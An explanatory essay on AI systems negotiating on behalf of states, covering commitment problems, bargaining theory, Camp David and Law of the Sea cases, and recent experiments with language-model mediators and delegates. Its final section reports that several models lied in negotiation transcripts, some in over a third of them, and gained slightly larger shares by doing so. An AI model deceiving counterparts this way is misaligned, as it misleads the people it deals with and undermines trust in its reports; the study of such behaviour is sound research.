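# AI delegates bargaining for states, and the danger of premature commitment

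## What it means for an AI to bargain for a state

States negotiate with one another over many matters, such as borders, tariffs, fishing quotas, arms limits and ceasefires. A government picks a person to represent it, gives that person instructions, and decides at the end whether to accept the negotiated text. In the last few years, foreign ministries have begun to use AI for parts of this work, mostly the reading and writing, and some people who study diplomacy expect AI systems to take on part of the bargaining as well.

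An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates on behalf of a state, its principal. If two states each send one, the delegates might find treaties that leave both countries better off than those human diplomats would reach, because software can work through far more packages of terms than a delegation can in a week of talks. But they might instead lock their states into incompatible demands, because software can also fix a position and announce it before a minister has had time to read the other side's last message.

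Much depends on what a government lets the AI do.

### Four roles

"Using AI in negotiations" covers at least four arrangements, and they carry very different risks:

- An analyst reads and reports. It summarises documents, tracks what other governments have said, and estimates how they would respond to a proposal.
- A drafter writes text, from talking points up to a whole agreement. A person decides whether the other side ever sees it.
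- A delegate whose deals need approval exchanges offers with the other side and can reach a provisional agreement. The state owes nothing until a human authority, such as a minister or a parliament, says yes.
- A delegate that can bind makes agreements that hold its state from the moment it accepts them.

Analysts and drafters are advisers, and only the two kinds of delegate bargain in the state's place. (Whether international law would recognise an AI's acceptance at all is a separate matter, which turns on the rules about who may represent a state.)

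These distinctions are less clear in practice. An official who approves forty provisional deals a day without reading them has little control over them, even if their approval is formally required. And an AI with no formal power to bind anyone may still make an offer that its government finds embarrassing to withdraw.

### What governments use now

Most of the AI in foreign ministries today is used for analysis. At a panel in Delhi in February 2026, Raphael Leuner, a data scientist at the German Federal Foreign Office, said that diplomats spend much of their time reading through large numbers of documents to work out what other countries want and what companies, academics and campaign groups are contributing to the process. Leuner's team builds tools for that work, mainly from open-source software. When a student asked which parts of foreign policy AI could automate, Norman Schulz, a diplomat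 in the same ministry, said that "there's always going to be the human that is making the decision". Both remarks come from the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026).

Other ministries give similar accounts. By June 2026 the US State Department's own chatbot, StateChat, had more than 62,000 users and had spread to 98% of American diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* describes the department's main aim as saving time on writing and research, including the cables that embassies send home. A Canadian government pilot goes a little further: its agents write or update briefs unprompted in response to news events. GCcollab's *The DiploAgent* reports 23 participants and more than 100 documents sent, about 80 of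 them daily or weekly briefs. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built a personal "second brain" from open-source software to organise transcripts and speeches. The Star's *Can AI broker peace?* (2026) quotes his rule for using it: "you can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability".

An experiment in Bonn in July 2025 came closer to the bargaining. Climate negotiators from nine African countries met on the campus of the United Nations climate secretariat and used AI to rank their priorities and look for common ground. Climate talks can cover more than 120 agenda items in a few days, with over 100,000 pages of material, and small delegations cannot read it all. The system generated structured questions for the participants, pointed out perspectives they had overlooked and combined their inputs as they went. In feedback after the sessions, 91% of participants reported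 insights they would otherwise have missed, and the organisers estimated that coordination time fell by 60%. Both figures deserve some caution because they come from *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, a World Economic Forum article by the people who run ComplexChaos, the start-up that co-led the project. They also measure how the preparation felt to participants, not whether the nine countries later got better terms.

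Diplomats also use AI for drafting, though ministries differ on how much of this they allow or admit to. Pavel Slunkin, a former diplomat writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that diplomats already use AI to draft bilateral agreements and stress-test their arguments, often teaching themselves how (Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*). The British Foreign Office describes a more limited use. Seema Malhotra, a junior minister there, told Parliament in April 2026 that staff routinely use AI for administrative tasks, research and filling in standard templates, but not to draft policy advice or legislation. Her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026), does not mention treaty texts.

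The most direct description of AI drafting from a working negotiator comes from Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special representative for economic cooperation with foreign countries. On 27 November 2026 he told journalists that you load data into the model and ask what an agreement would look like, then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. He thought Russian models could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough", and added that people must always check the output and that the human role is crucial. The Russian business news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ) reported the remarks in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026). It is unclear which model Dmitriev had in mind. *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), from another Russian news agency,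 АПН, pointed out that he had shortly before described conversations about Russia with Grok, an American model.

Some planned uses would have AI systems bargain, but only in rehearsal. Slunkin imagines a ministry having two agents, one for each side, negotiate thousands of scenarios before the real talks. Tono Pérez-Hernández, a serving diplomat, proposes something similar for the United Nations in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*. Several agents, each trained on one delegation's past positions and votes, would react to a draft resolution before anyone proposes it in public. Software that can do this well already has most of the skills a delegate would need, but it lacks a counterpart on the other side and the authority to bargain for a state.

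AI delegates exist outside diplomacy. Walmart uses a chatbot from Pactum to renegotiate terms with its smaller suppliers, and the bot has reached a deal in most of its negotiations, according to Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf*. This is much easier than negotiating at a peace conference because the deals are small and alike, courts can enforce the contracts, and losing one supplier would do Walmart little harm.

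No state is publicly known to have let an AI agent bind it to an agreement with another state. None of the ministries above describes an AI exchanging offers with a foreign government, with or without a requirement for approval. Because diplomacy is secretive, the lack of a public case is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be in a field such as banking, but officials' public statements also strongly suggest that there has been none.

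Some observers expect AI delegates that need approval to become a reality. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told American public radio in 2025 that AIs might eventually "start the negotiation themselves" and leave human negotiators to settle the last pieces (Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*). Slunkin is more doubtful about the timing and thinks negotiation will probably be the hardest diplomatic function to hand over completely. Researchers at the Belfer Center's MOVE 37 project, which builds AI tools for negotiators, want to keep human authority central. One of them, Charlie Posniak, named problems any delegate would face: the other side misleads on purpose, positions shift during the talks, and with many parties it is hard even to define a successful outcome. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy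 and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises the discussion.

### Two states and two issues

Posniak's last problem, what counts as success, is easier to handle with only two parties and some numbers. In this example, two neighbouring states, A and B, dispute who gets the water of a shared river and who may fish in a bay. A values the whole river at 70 points and the whole bay at 30, while B values the river at 30 and the bay at 70. They can divide either one in any proportion, and half of either is worth half its points. If the talks fail, the disputes continue and each state ends up with 20 points.

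| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20 | 20 |
| Split the river and the bay evenly | 50 | 50 |
| A takes the river, B takes the bay | 70 | 70 |
| A takes the river and half the bay | 85 | 35 |
| B takes the bay and half the river | 35 | 85 |

The top row shows the disagreement point, which is what each state gets if they reach no agreement. Neither state has reason to sign anything that gives it less than 20.

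Splitting both issues evenly looks fair and beats having no deal, but it gives A fishing that it doesn't much want and B water that it doesn't much want. A gets 35 points from the river and 15 from the bay, B gets the reverse, and both total 50. If each state instead takes all of the issue it values more, both rise to 70. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one side better off and no side worse off. The extra 20 points apiece are joint gains, which the agreement creates rather than transfers from one state to the other. Human negotiators often miss such trades, partly because each side hides what it cares about most.

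No further Pareto improvement is possible from 70 and 70. To see why, add the two scores together. The total is largest when each issue goes to the state that values it more, and that gives 140. Any change that raised one state's score without lowering the other's would push the total above 140, which cannot happen. (The adding is only a device for the proof. Nothing here assumes that a point means as much to A as it does to B.)

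The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements that allow no Pareto improvement. It includes the swap and the two lopsided deals at the bottom of the table. In the deal where A gets the river and half the bay, B can do better than 35 only if A gives something up, so the deal is on the frontier, yet B would much rather have the wasteful even split. Bargaining involves both reaching the frontier and choosing a point on it, and the two states' interests conflict directly over which point to choose. Dmitriev's follow-up question to the model, about making a draft reflect Russia's position more, sounds mostly like part of that conflict, though a change that meets a Russian concern and takes little from the other side could also be a joint gain. The Bonn sessions were closer to the task of reaching the frontier.

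### Why the power to bind cuts both ways

Suppose A tries to force the choice by having its parliament pass a law before the talks. The law is very hard to repeal and forbids any treaty giving A less than the whole river and half the bay. This is a commitment, meaning an act that removes a side's own later options, or makes them harder to take, so that others must treat its position as fixed. B must now choose between 35 points from a deal on A's terms and 20 from no deal. If B cares only about points, it signs, and A gets 15 more points than it would have from the swap.

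But suppose that in the same week B's parliament, without knowing of A's law, forbids any treaty giving B less than the whole bay and half the river. Together the two laws require one and a half rivers and one and a half bays, so no treaty can satisfy both. Both states fall back to 20, although a deal worth 70 to each was available. Each made a premature commitment, which is a commitment a side makes before it knows enough about the other side's position or commitments to see that its own is compatible with them.

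A threat is a commitment to harm the other side unless it complies, usually by doing something that also harms the side making the threat. Suppose A demands the river and four-fifths of the bay, which would leave B with 14 points. B would normally refuse, because it gets 20 points if there is no deal. So A adds that it will blockade B's ports if B refuses, which would leave B with 5 points and A with 15. If B believes this, it will accept the treaty, even though the treaty is worse for B than having no deal and no blockade. But B has good reason to doubt the threat. Once B has refused, A does better to skip the blockade and keep its own 20 points, so the threat works only if A has somehow made itself unable to back down.

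States can have good reason to give a delegate that kind of firmness, because good deals often need it. The swap won't happen all at once. B might have to remove its pumping stations from the river this year, and A might have to withdraw its boats from the bay next year. Once the pumps are gone, A would do better to keep fishing. B can foresee this, so it leaves its pumps in place, and both states stay at 20. This is a commitment problem, in which a mutually good deal fails because a side cannot credibly promise to keep it. A could rescue the deal by binding itself to leave the bay, for example through a delegate whose commitments A's government could not revoke.

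The same delegate could bind A to the 85-point demand or to the blockade. B would believe A's promise to withdraw its boats because A could no longer change its mind, and B would believe the threat for the same reason. If the delegate's deals need approval, its promises and threats are both less credible, since B must still wait to see what A's ministers do. Giving the delegate the power to bind A would help with the pumps and the boats, but it would also make the threat of a blockade credible unless A limits what the delegate may sign.

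## Why negotiators miss agreements that would help both sides

Two states can miss a deal like the swap of river for bay for at least three reasons. Their negotiators may never look for it, because they consider few options and assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt their own. They may withhold the facts that would reveal it, because the other side could use those facts against them. Or both governments may want the deal but lose the vote on it at home. AI would probably help a lot with poor search, less with secrecy, and least with a hostile parliament. A forecast about AI diplomacy therefore depends partly on which of these obstacles matters most.

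### Poor search and the belief in a fixed pie

*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments on "lose-lose" agreements, which both sides like less than another agreement they could have reached. In the plainest cases, both sides want the same thing on some issue but settle on something else. For example, a recruiter and a job candidate might both prefer the Boston office but agree on Denver because each assumed that the other wanted the opposite. In its summary of earlier research, *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reports that this happened in about one in five agreements. It adds that negotiators tend to keep treating the issues as a contest even while they are learning that the other side's priorities differ from theirs.

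People playing assigned roles in an experiment have less time to prepare than a foreign ministry, so one in five is probably too high an estimate of how often two governments would miss an agreement on an issue where they want the same thing. But treaty negotiations also have more possible agreements to consider. With ten issues and five possible outcomes on each, there are nearly ten million packages, of which a delegation might seriously discuss a few dozen.

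Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, found that negotiators with little trust in each other can still achieve joint gains by making offers on several issues at once. This could work partly because a state's reactions to whole packages gradually reveal what it cares about, even if it never answers a direct question. Software is well suited to inferring these priorities, since it can keep track of what each refusal implies.

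But an AI can only search for good packages if it knows what its own side wants. Real governments rarely have a table of points like the one for the river and the bay. The fisheries ministry and the defence ministry may disagree about what a concession is worth, and the government may not settle the question until it has to respond to a concrete offer.

### What secrecy costs, even in the best case

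Better search doesn't help much if both sides misstate what they want, and they often have reason to. As Yang and Nyarko put it, both sides share the gains from disclosure, while the risk of exploitation falls on whoever discloses.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite worked out how much this must cost in a simple case. Suppose one state controls a disused port and a neighbour wants to lease it. The theorem in Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, applies under these conditions:

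- There is one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object, and the buyer can pay in money.
- Each side knows what the object is worth to it. It knows only the range and the probabilities for the other side's value, and the two values are independent.
- Every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, and each simply adds the money to the value of the object.
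- Taking part is voluntary. Once a side knows its own value, it must not expect to lose by bargaining.
- No outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither side would expect to do better by changing its own.)

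To see why, suppose each state's value for the port is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, say in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that some procedure produces every worthwhile deal. A buyer with value *v* would then get the port with probability *v*, because that is the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value, *v* + *d*, could copy that buyer's behaviour. It would pay the same and get the port just as often, but because it values the port more, it would gain *d* times *v* more than the first buyer. The procedure must leave it at least that much better off, or it will copy. Adding up these differences from a value of zero shows that a buyer with value *v* must expect to gain at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 across all possible buyers.

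The same argument gives the seller an average of at least 1/6, so the two sides together need at least 1/3. But the deals produce an average of only 1/6, because half of all possible pairs have a worthwhile deal and the average gap between the two values in those pairs is 1/3. The shortfall of 1/6 is the smallest outside subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite say would be needed, and it equals the entire expected gain from trade.

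Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Under a simple rule that achieves this, each side names a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. In the equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found for this game, a seller with value *s* asks for 2/3*s* + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers 2/3*b* + 1/12. If the port is worth 0.50 to the seller and 0.60 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.58, the buyer offers about 0.48, and the talks fail, although any price between 0.50 and 0.60 would have suited both.

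| | Every worthwhile deal happens | Best that bargaining can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 1/2 | 9/32 |
| Average gain from a deal | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Expected gain overall | 1/6 | 9/64 |

So the best procedure captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. It loses about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the deals with the least to gain, because the two sides' values are close. That loss is fairly mild for a lease. It would matter more in negotiations where failure does much more harm than the loss of the possible gain, such as ceasefire talks.

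There are exceptions, and some matter for treaties. The Ohio State University lecture notes *Myerson and Satterthwaite, "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading," JET 1983* cover two. If the buyer's lowest possible value for the object is above the seller's highest, they can fix a price in between and always trade. And if each side already owns half of the object, full efficiency is possible in the example with values between 0 and 1. Each side reports its value, and the one with the higher report buys the other's half for a third of that report. Since neither knows whether it will end up buying or selling, the temptation to exaggerate cancels the temptation to understate. Two states may therefore find it easier to reassign a territory they administer jointly than one that only one of them holds.

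Treaties usually cover more than one asset, and whether bundling them helps depends on who owns them. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, finds that the obstacle can shrink when one side owns several assets that partly substitute for each other. When each side owns one asset and wants the other's, which looks more like a diplomatic swap, the obstacle stays unless the assets are worth more together. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is sometimes possible when the assumption about money is relaxed. The theorem therefore shows that two perfectly rational sides can fail to make a deal both would want, even with nothing wrong with their search, but it does not prove that every treaty negotiation must lose some of the possible gains.

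### Why faster agents do not escape

AI delegates could not avoid this problem by exchanging a million offers where diplomats exchange ten, because the theorem holds regardless of the number or speed of offers. Any bargaining procedure, however long, has some equilibrium, and a mediator could reproduce its results by asking both sides for their values, working out what each would have done, and imposing the outcome. If either side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original procedure, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Economists call this the revelation principle, and it is why a result about procedures in which both sides report their values honestly covers all the others.

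A neutral AI mediator that only collected reports and proposed a price would face the same limit, because each side would have the same reasons to distort its reports. Making the delegates more rational than people doesn't help either. Diplomats are sometimes more candid than is in their interest, and a delegate trained only to get the best result for its principal might lose that candour. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites an early example from 2017, in which an agent trained by trial and error to negotiate reached agreement with people less often than one trained to imitate people.

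Many real negotiations presumably fall short of the 84% limit because negotiators run out of time or choose bad procedures. AI delegates might recover some of that loss by bargaining faster, but to exceed the limit they would have to change one of the conditions it depends on.

### Proving things, on condition

The theorem assumes, without saying so, that neither side can prove its value to the other. The Ohio State University notes state this condition explicitly, and it is the one most open to change. A buyer that could prove the port was worth only 0.3 to it would do so to get a lower price. Buyers who stayed silent would then seem to value the port more, so those with the next-lowest values would want to prove theirs too, and so on up the range. Under some conditions, this unravelling reveals all the values.

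Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, give the example of two countries disputing a territory. One has a strong army and could prove it by admitting inspectors, which would persuade its rival to offer better terms. But the inspectors would also learn the location of a weak point in the strong country's defences. Without that knowledge, the rival would not risk a sneak attack, because it would have to guess between two locations and would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. So the strong country keeps the inspectors out, the rival underestimates it, and they can end up in a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

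DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making the disclosure conditional. Each side hands its decisions to a program that the other side's program can examine. Each program proves its side's private facts only if the other is committed to doing the same and to carrying out an agreed deal. Otherwise it reveals nothing and takes whatever action holds the other side to the lowest payoff. In the example, the strong country would open its bases only to a rival whose program could not order the sneak attack.

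The paper proves that any feasible outcome can then be an equilibrium, as long as each side expects at least as much from it as it could get by refusing and being punished by an opponent whose private facts it does not know. These outcomes include fully efficient ones that the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out, but also wasteful ones. The result therefore shows that good agreements are possible, but not that the programs would choose them.

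One difficulty is that if each program waits to see whether the other will disclose, neither ever does. The paper's solution is for each program to simulate the other, but to cooperate unconditionally with some small probability, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops. This makes the programs slightly exploitable. If that probability is 1%, a cheat could gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

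DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems meet these assumptions. Each side has to verify that the program it examined is the one making the decisions. Examining a program might expose the secrets inside it, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both programs in a sealed environment that deletes itself if either copy tries to leak information. Neural networks trained separately may be unable to read each other's commitments. The two sides also still need to agree on which efficient deal to aim for, which is where their interests conflict.

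States face a further problem because outsiders can verify only some of what they hide. Inspectors can count missiles and measure reservoirs, but it is harder to establish how much a cabinet would give up for a port. Using AI delegates would not necessarily solve this. A government could write its lowest acceptable terms into its delegate's instructions and let the other delegate check them, but if it expects them to be read, it has a reason to write tougher terms than it means. The other side could then verify what the instructions say without learning any more about what the government would accept.

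### Deals that governments want and parliaments refuse

Two governments that are completely candid with each other may still fail to agree, because each also needs support at home. In a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each also bargains at home with the legislators, ministries and interest groups whose support the agreement needs. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win enough support at home a country's win-set. A treaty is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

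A deal can be good for a country overall and still lie outside its win-set. Giving up the bay in exchange for the river might be well worth it for a country, but members from fishing towns can block the deal if they hold the balance of power in its parliament. Compensation might persuade them, but only if they believe the payments will continue after the fishing fleet is gone.

Putnam also pointed out that a small win-set can be an advantage, because a negotiator who can truthfully say "my parliament would never pass that" may get better terms. Yoo and Sethi (2024), in *Group Bargaining*, study a related effect. They model two countries bargaining over a treaty whose gains fall unequally within each country, and examine how each country's internal bargaining rules affect its power against the other. Domestic constraints also worsen the secrecy problem. A government usually knows its own parliament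 better than foreigners do, so it can exaggerate how hard the vote would be to win, and the other side can't easily tell whether it is bluffing.

AI could help by estimating which packages would pass in both countries. That would save deals that fail because negotiators misjudged a vote. It would not help when no package would pass in both, and then a deal has to wait until somebody changes voters' minds or pays the people who would lose from it.

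### The seabed-mining model

The Law of the Sea talks of the 1970s are probably the best historical test of what a computer can add to a negotiation, because delegates used one. About 150 countries negotiated rules for the oceans, including who could mine the mineral-rich nodules on the deep seabed and what mining companies should pay to a new international authority. Developing countries wanted large payments, and industrial countries worried that these would stop anyone from mining. Nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially, so neither group knew what a company could afford.

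J. D. Nyhart and colleagues at MIT built a computer model of the costs and revenues of a mining project. The best-known account of its effect is in Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, which LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference* summarises. According to the handbook, India proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site and the United States wanted no initial fee. The model showed that India's fee, due about five years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible. It also showed that companies could afford some fee. The American delegates, who had been relying mostly on figures from the companies, had not known this. Both countries changed their positions.

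This is a tidy teaching story, but James Sebenius, who worked with the American delegation, describes the same mechanism more generally. His *The computer as mediator* (1982) looks at four policy negotiations that used analytic models. It concludes that a model can help the sides find joint gains and move without seeming to concede to each other, if it appears independent and credible. In *A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention*, Nyhart and Dauer (1986) report that many of the delegations used the MIT model. They value it as a way to answer "what if" questions, though Nyhart was hardly a neutral judge of it.

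The model mainly solved a search problem, because delegates could use it to test whether a proposed payment scheme would leave an industry to tax. It also made secrecy less harmful in one respect, since an outside estimate of mining costs meant that delegates depended less on the figures companies kept to themselves. Delegates could not use it to learn what other governments would ultimately accept.

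*Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984) credits the talks with a sophisticated agreement on mining finance and considers several explanations for it. One is the outside model, and another is that negotiators combined issues. The treaty's central trade was between seabed minerals and navigation, which mattered greatly to the naval powers.

A cost model could not settle every dispute. Countries also disagreed over who would control the authority's decisions. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) quote an earlier scholar as saying that whoever controlled those decisions "essentially controlled the effort to mine the deep seabed". Sebenius says more generally that models may be irrelevant where basic values or ideologies clash.

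After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, he ordered a review of the treaty. On 30 April 1982 the conference approved it by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against (Ross and Knauss, 1982, *How the Law of the Sea Treaty Will Affect U.S. Marine Science*). The UN Secretary-General later held informal consultations, whose origins Kikugawa examines in a thesis on the negotiations. These led to a revised deal in 1994 that dropped most of the detailed payment terms. The United States signed the revision, but the Senate has never approved it. So the formula that the model helped to produce never took effect. In March 2026 delegates to the Seabed Authority were again negotiating royalties and profit-sharing, using an updated fiscal model from an intergovernmental mining forum (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

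Delegates on both sides of the conference came to accept a single outside model, the MIT model. If every ministry instead brings its own AI, each may arrive with its own forecasts. Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, borrows the phrase "the battle of the printout" for negotiations in which each side uses computer models to confuse or bully the other. Samarasan argues that models help when all parties accept them, understand them at some level and feel that they own the process. Two secret and much more capable models would meet none of these conditions.

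### The single text at Camp David

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter brought the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David for thirteen days. Egypt wanted to recover all of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Israel feared having Egyptian tanks on its border again. Any line dividing the peninsula would have left both unhappy. But Egypt's main concern was sovereignty and Israel's was security, so the eventual deal could address both by returning all of Sinai to Egypt and keeping large parts of it demilitarised.

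The Americans brokered the agreement using what negotiators call a single negotiating text. They wrote a draft that neither side had proposed, asked each side separately what was wrong with it, and revised it, going through about 23 drafts. Along the way, Begin and Sadat only had to criticise the text, without making concessions to each other. At the end, each had to decide whether to accept the whole package.

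This helped with search, since the drafters learned more about what each side needed from every round of criticism. It also helped with secrecy, because Begin and Sadat could tell Carter things they would not tell each other. By Carter's account, Sadat privately gave him a list of concessions that Egypt could make later in the talks. This worked because Sadat trusted Carter. A government would have to decide whether it trusted an AI mediator, and whoever ran it, in the same way.

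Domestic politics was a separate obstacle, because Begin had promised to keep the Israeli settlements in Sinai. He would not agree to remove them himself, but he agreed to let Israel's parliament vote on their removal. Parliament approved the accords by 84 to 19 within two weeks.

It is hard to say how much the drafting method contributed to the outcome. Fisher had recommended it to the American secretary of state before the summit, so he had a stake in praising it in *Getting to Yes*. Sadat had already taken a great political risk by visiting Jerusalem in 1977. Carter put heavy pressure on both leaders, and the United States followed the peace treaty of 1979 with billions of dollars in grants and loans, including money to replace two Israeli air bases. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem assumes there is no outside subsidy of this kind, which can buy agreements that two secretive parties would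 not reach alone. An AI that wrote all 23 drafts in an afternoon still could not have provided that money.

### Improving a deal after it is made

Howard Raiffa, a founder of the field of negotiation analysis, proposed a procedure in 1985 that separates the search for joint gains from the fight over who gets them. The sides first negotiate a deal. Then a neutral third party talks to each of them in confidence and proposes a replacement, which takes effect only if both accept. Otherwise the original deal stands. Raiffa called the result a post-settlement settlement. The third party looks for Pareto improvements, with the signed deal as the disagreement point.

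The procedure helps with search, and it may help with secrecy because some information becomes safer to reveal once a deal exists. Yang and Nyarko, who tested the idea with a language model as the third party, give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. Before the price is fixed, the buyer hides the deadline so the seller can't hold out for more. Afterwards the buyer can mention it, and may discover that the seller wants a quick sale too. They also describe a procurement experiment in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer would value most. Only 42% of bidders recommended that location before the auction, when doing so could drive down the price, but 94% of winners recommended it afterwards.

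Older trials of the procedure were disappointing. In one, 14 pairs with an inefficient deal reached the post-settlement stage. Six of them reopened the deal, and three improved it. In a larger trial, only 21 of the 163 pairs with inefficient deals ended up with better ones. Yang and Nyarko suggest that the results were poor partly because the software used preferences that people had stated before the talks and made them reopen an uncomfortable negotiation to get the gains.

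Raiffa's procedure also has limits that better software won't remove. If both sides know from the start that a second stage is coming, they may bargain differently in the first, for instance by holding back a concession to trade later. The two stages then form one longer bargaining procedure, and the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem still applies. Raiffa's procedure also requires an initial agreement. In the port example, all of the lost value is in leases that the two states never sign, so the third party would have nothing to improve.

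For treaties, timing adds a political difficulty. A leader who has just defended a hard-won text in parliament will not want to return a month later with a different one, even if it is better, and the new text may need another vote. A government that wanted to try Raiffa's procedure would do better to use it after the negotiators have settled their terms but before anyone announces them.

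## Whether AI negotiators find those agreements

Researchers have tested language models both as neutral go-betweens and as delegates for one side. The results for go-betweens are encouraging but few. Delegates almost always reach some deal. In one set of tests, the best delegates got more out of a multi-issue negotiation than trained people did, but in another, equally recent models missed a third or more of the possible gains.

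### A neutral model that improves a finished deal

Yang and Nyarko tested Raiffa's procedure in January 2026 with 344 Americans recruited online and put into pairs. One person in each pair played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. In the control group, the deal each pair reached by text chat was final. In the treatment group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after the chat. The model could read the chat and the deal, but it had only the details of each person's confidential instructions that the person chose to share. From the two interviews, it wrote a replacement deal for both people to accept or reject.

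Both people accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. Only one person accepted in nine pairs, and neither did in one. The acceptance rate was much higher than in the older trials of the procedure. The treatment group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the control group.

Yang and Nyarko conclude that the model routinely found Pareto improvements. Acceptance is some evidence for this, because anyone who expected to lose could keep the original deal without penalty. But it shows only that both people thought the new deal was at least as good, and the exercise had no table of points to check their judgment against. The proposals kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs. They added other terms, mostly about when and how to pay (70 pairs) and who would handle the transfer (65). Only 12 of the 75 original deals had contained anything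 besides a price.

Some of these additions probably had real value, since a closing date matters to a buyer in a hurry. Others may have been harmless boilerplate that changed little. Participants knew that a bonus of up to $3 depended on the quality of their whole agreement, so a longer, more professional-looking contract may have seemed safer. The control group also was not interviewed, and Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention.

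A Pareto improvement can also fall far short of the frontier. Most of these proposals are comparable to a better timetable or a clearer inspection clause in a treaty. Such changes are useful, but much less valuable than discovering that one state should take the river and the other the bay.

Some evidence comes from disputes with scored outcomes. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI mediators with human ones and finds that the AI mediators did better where the two sides had a lot to gain from trading one issue for another. They also suggested trade-offs more often, averaging 0.38 on the paper's measure against 0.07 for the human mediators. At least part of their advantage may come from simply suggesting trade-offs, which human mediators could also do but seldom did.

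### Delegates compared with people

A neutral model can receive information from both sides in confidence, whereas a delegate has only its own side's preferences and has to infer the other's while competing with it.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, tested delegates on exercises from business-school negotiation courses. In one, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiate several terms of a job offer, each with a private scoring scheme. The researchers measured the two sides' combined gain over having no deal as a percentage of the largest combined gain possible. On this measure, splitting the river and the bay evenly would score 60%, because each state gains 30 points over its disagreement point when it could have gained 50.

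The 23 student pairs averaged 87%. Two copies of GPT-5 negotiating with each other averaged 96%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students. But several models did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75%.

The researchers then added scaffolding, which is software around the model that structures its work. It had the model record what the other side seemed to want and plan each round before writing a message. With this help, no model did significantly worse than the students. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90% and Grok 3 went from 85% to 96%, while GPT-5 gained only a point. The weaker models could apparently make good trades but did not keep track of what they needed to know. These scores may still overstate the models' ability somewhat, because two copies of one model may understand each other better than two rival governments'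 systems would.

GPT-5 also negotiated against the students directly. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, it took 60% of the gain. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, it took 46%, which was not significantly different from half. Those students had just finished a semester's course and received extra coaching on this type of negotiation. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which students with this much training did about as well as professional negotiators. But a job offer is a smaller problem than one a diplomat has worked on for ten years.

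The models lied fairly often. Other language models, whose judgements the researchers checked against people's, rated the transcripts for lies. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 about 34% and Grok 4 about 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied more when price was the only issue (50%) than when there were several (23%). This may be because haggling over a price is largely a matter of making claims about costs and rival offers that nobody can check. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share. So AI delegates seem to create their own version of the secrecy problem.

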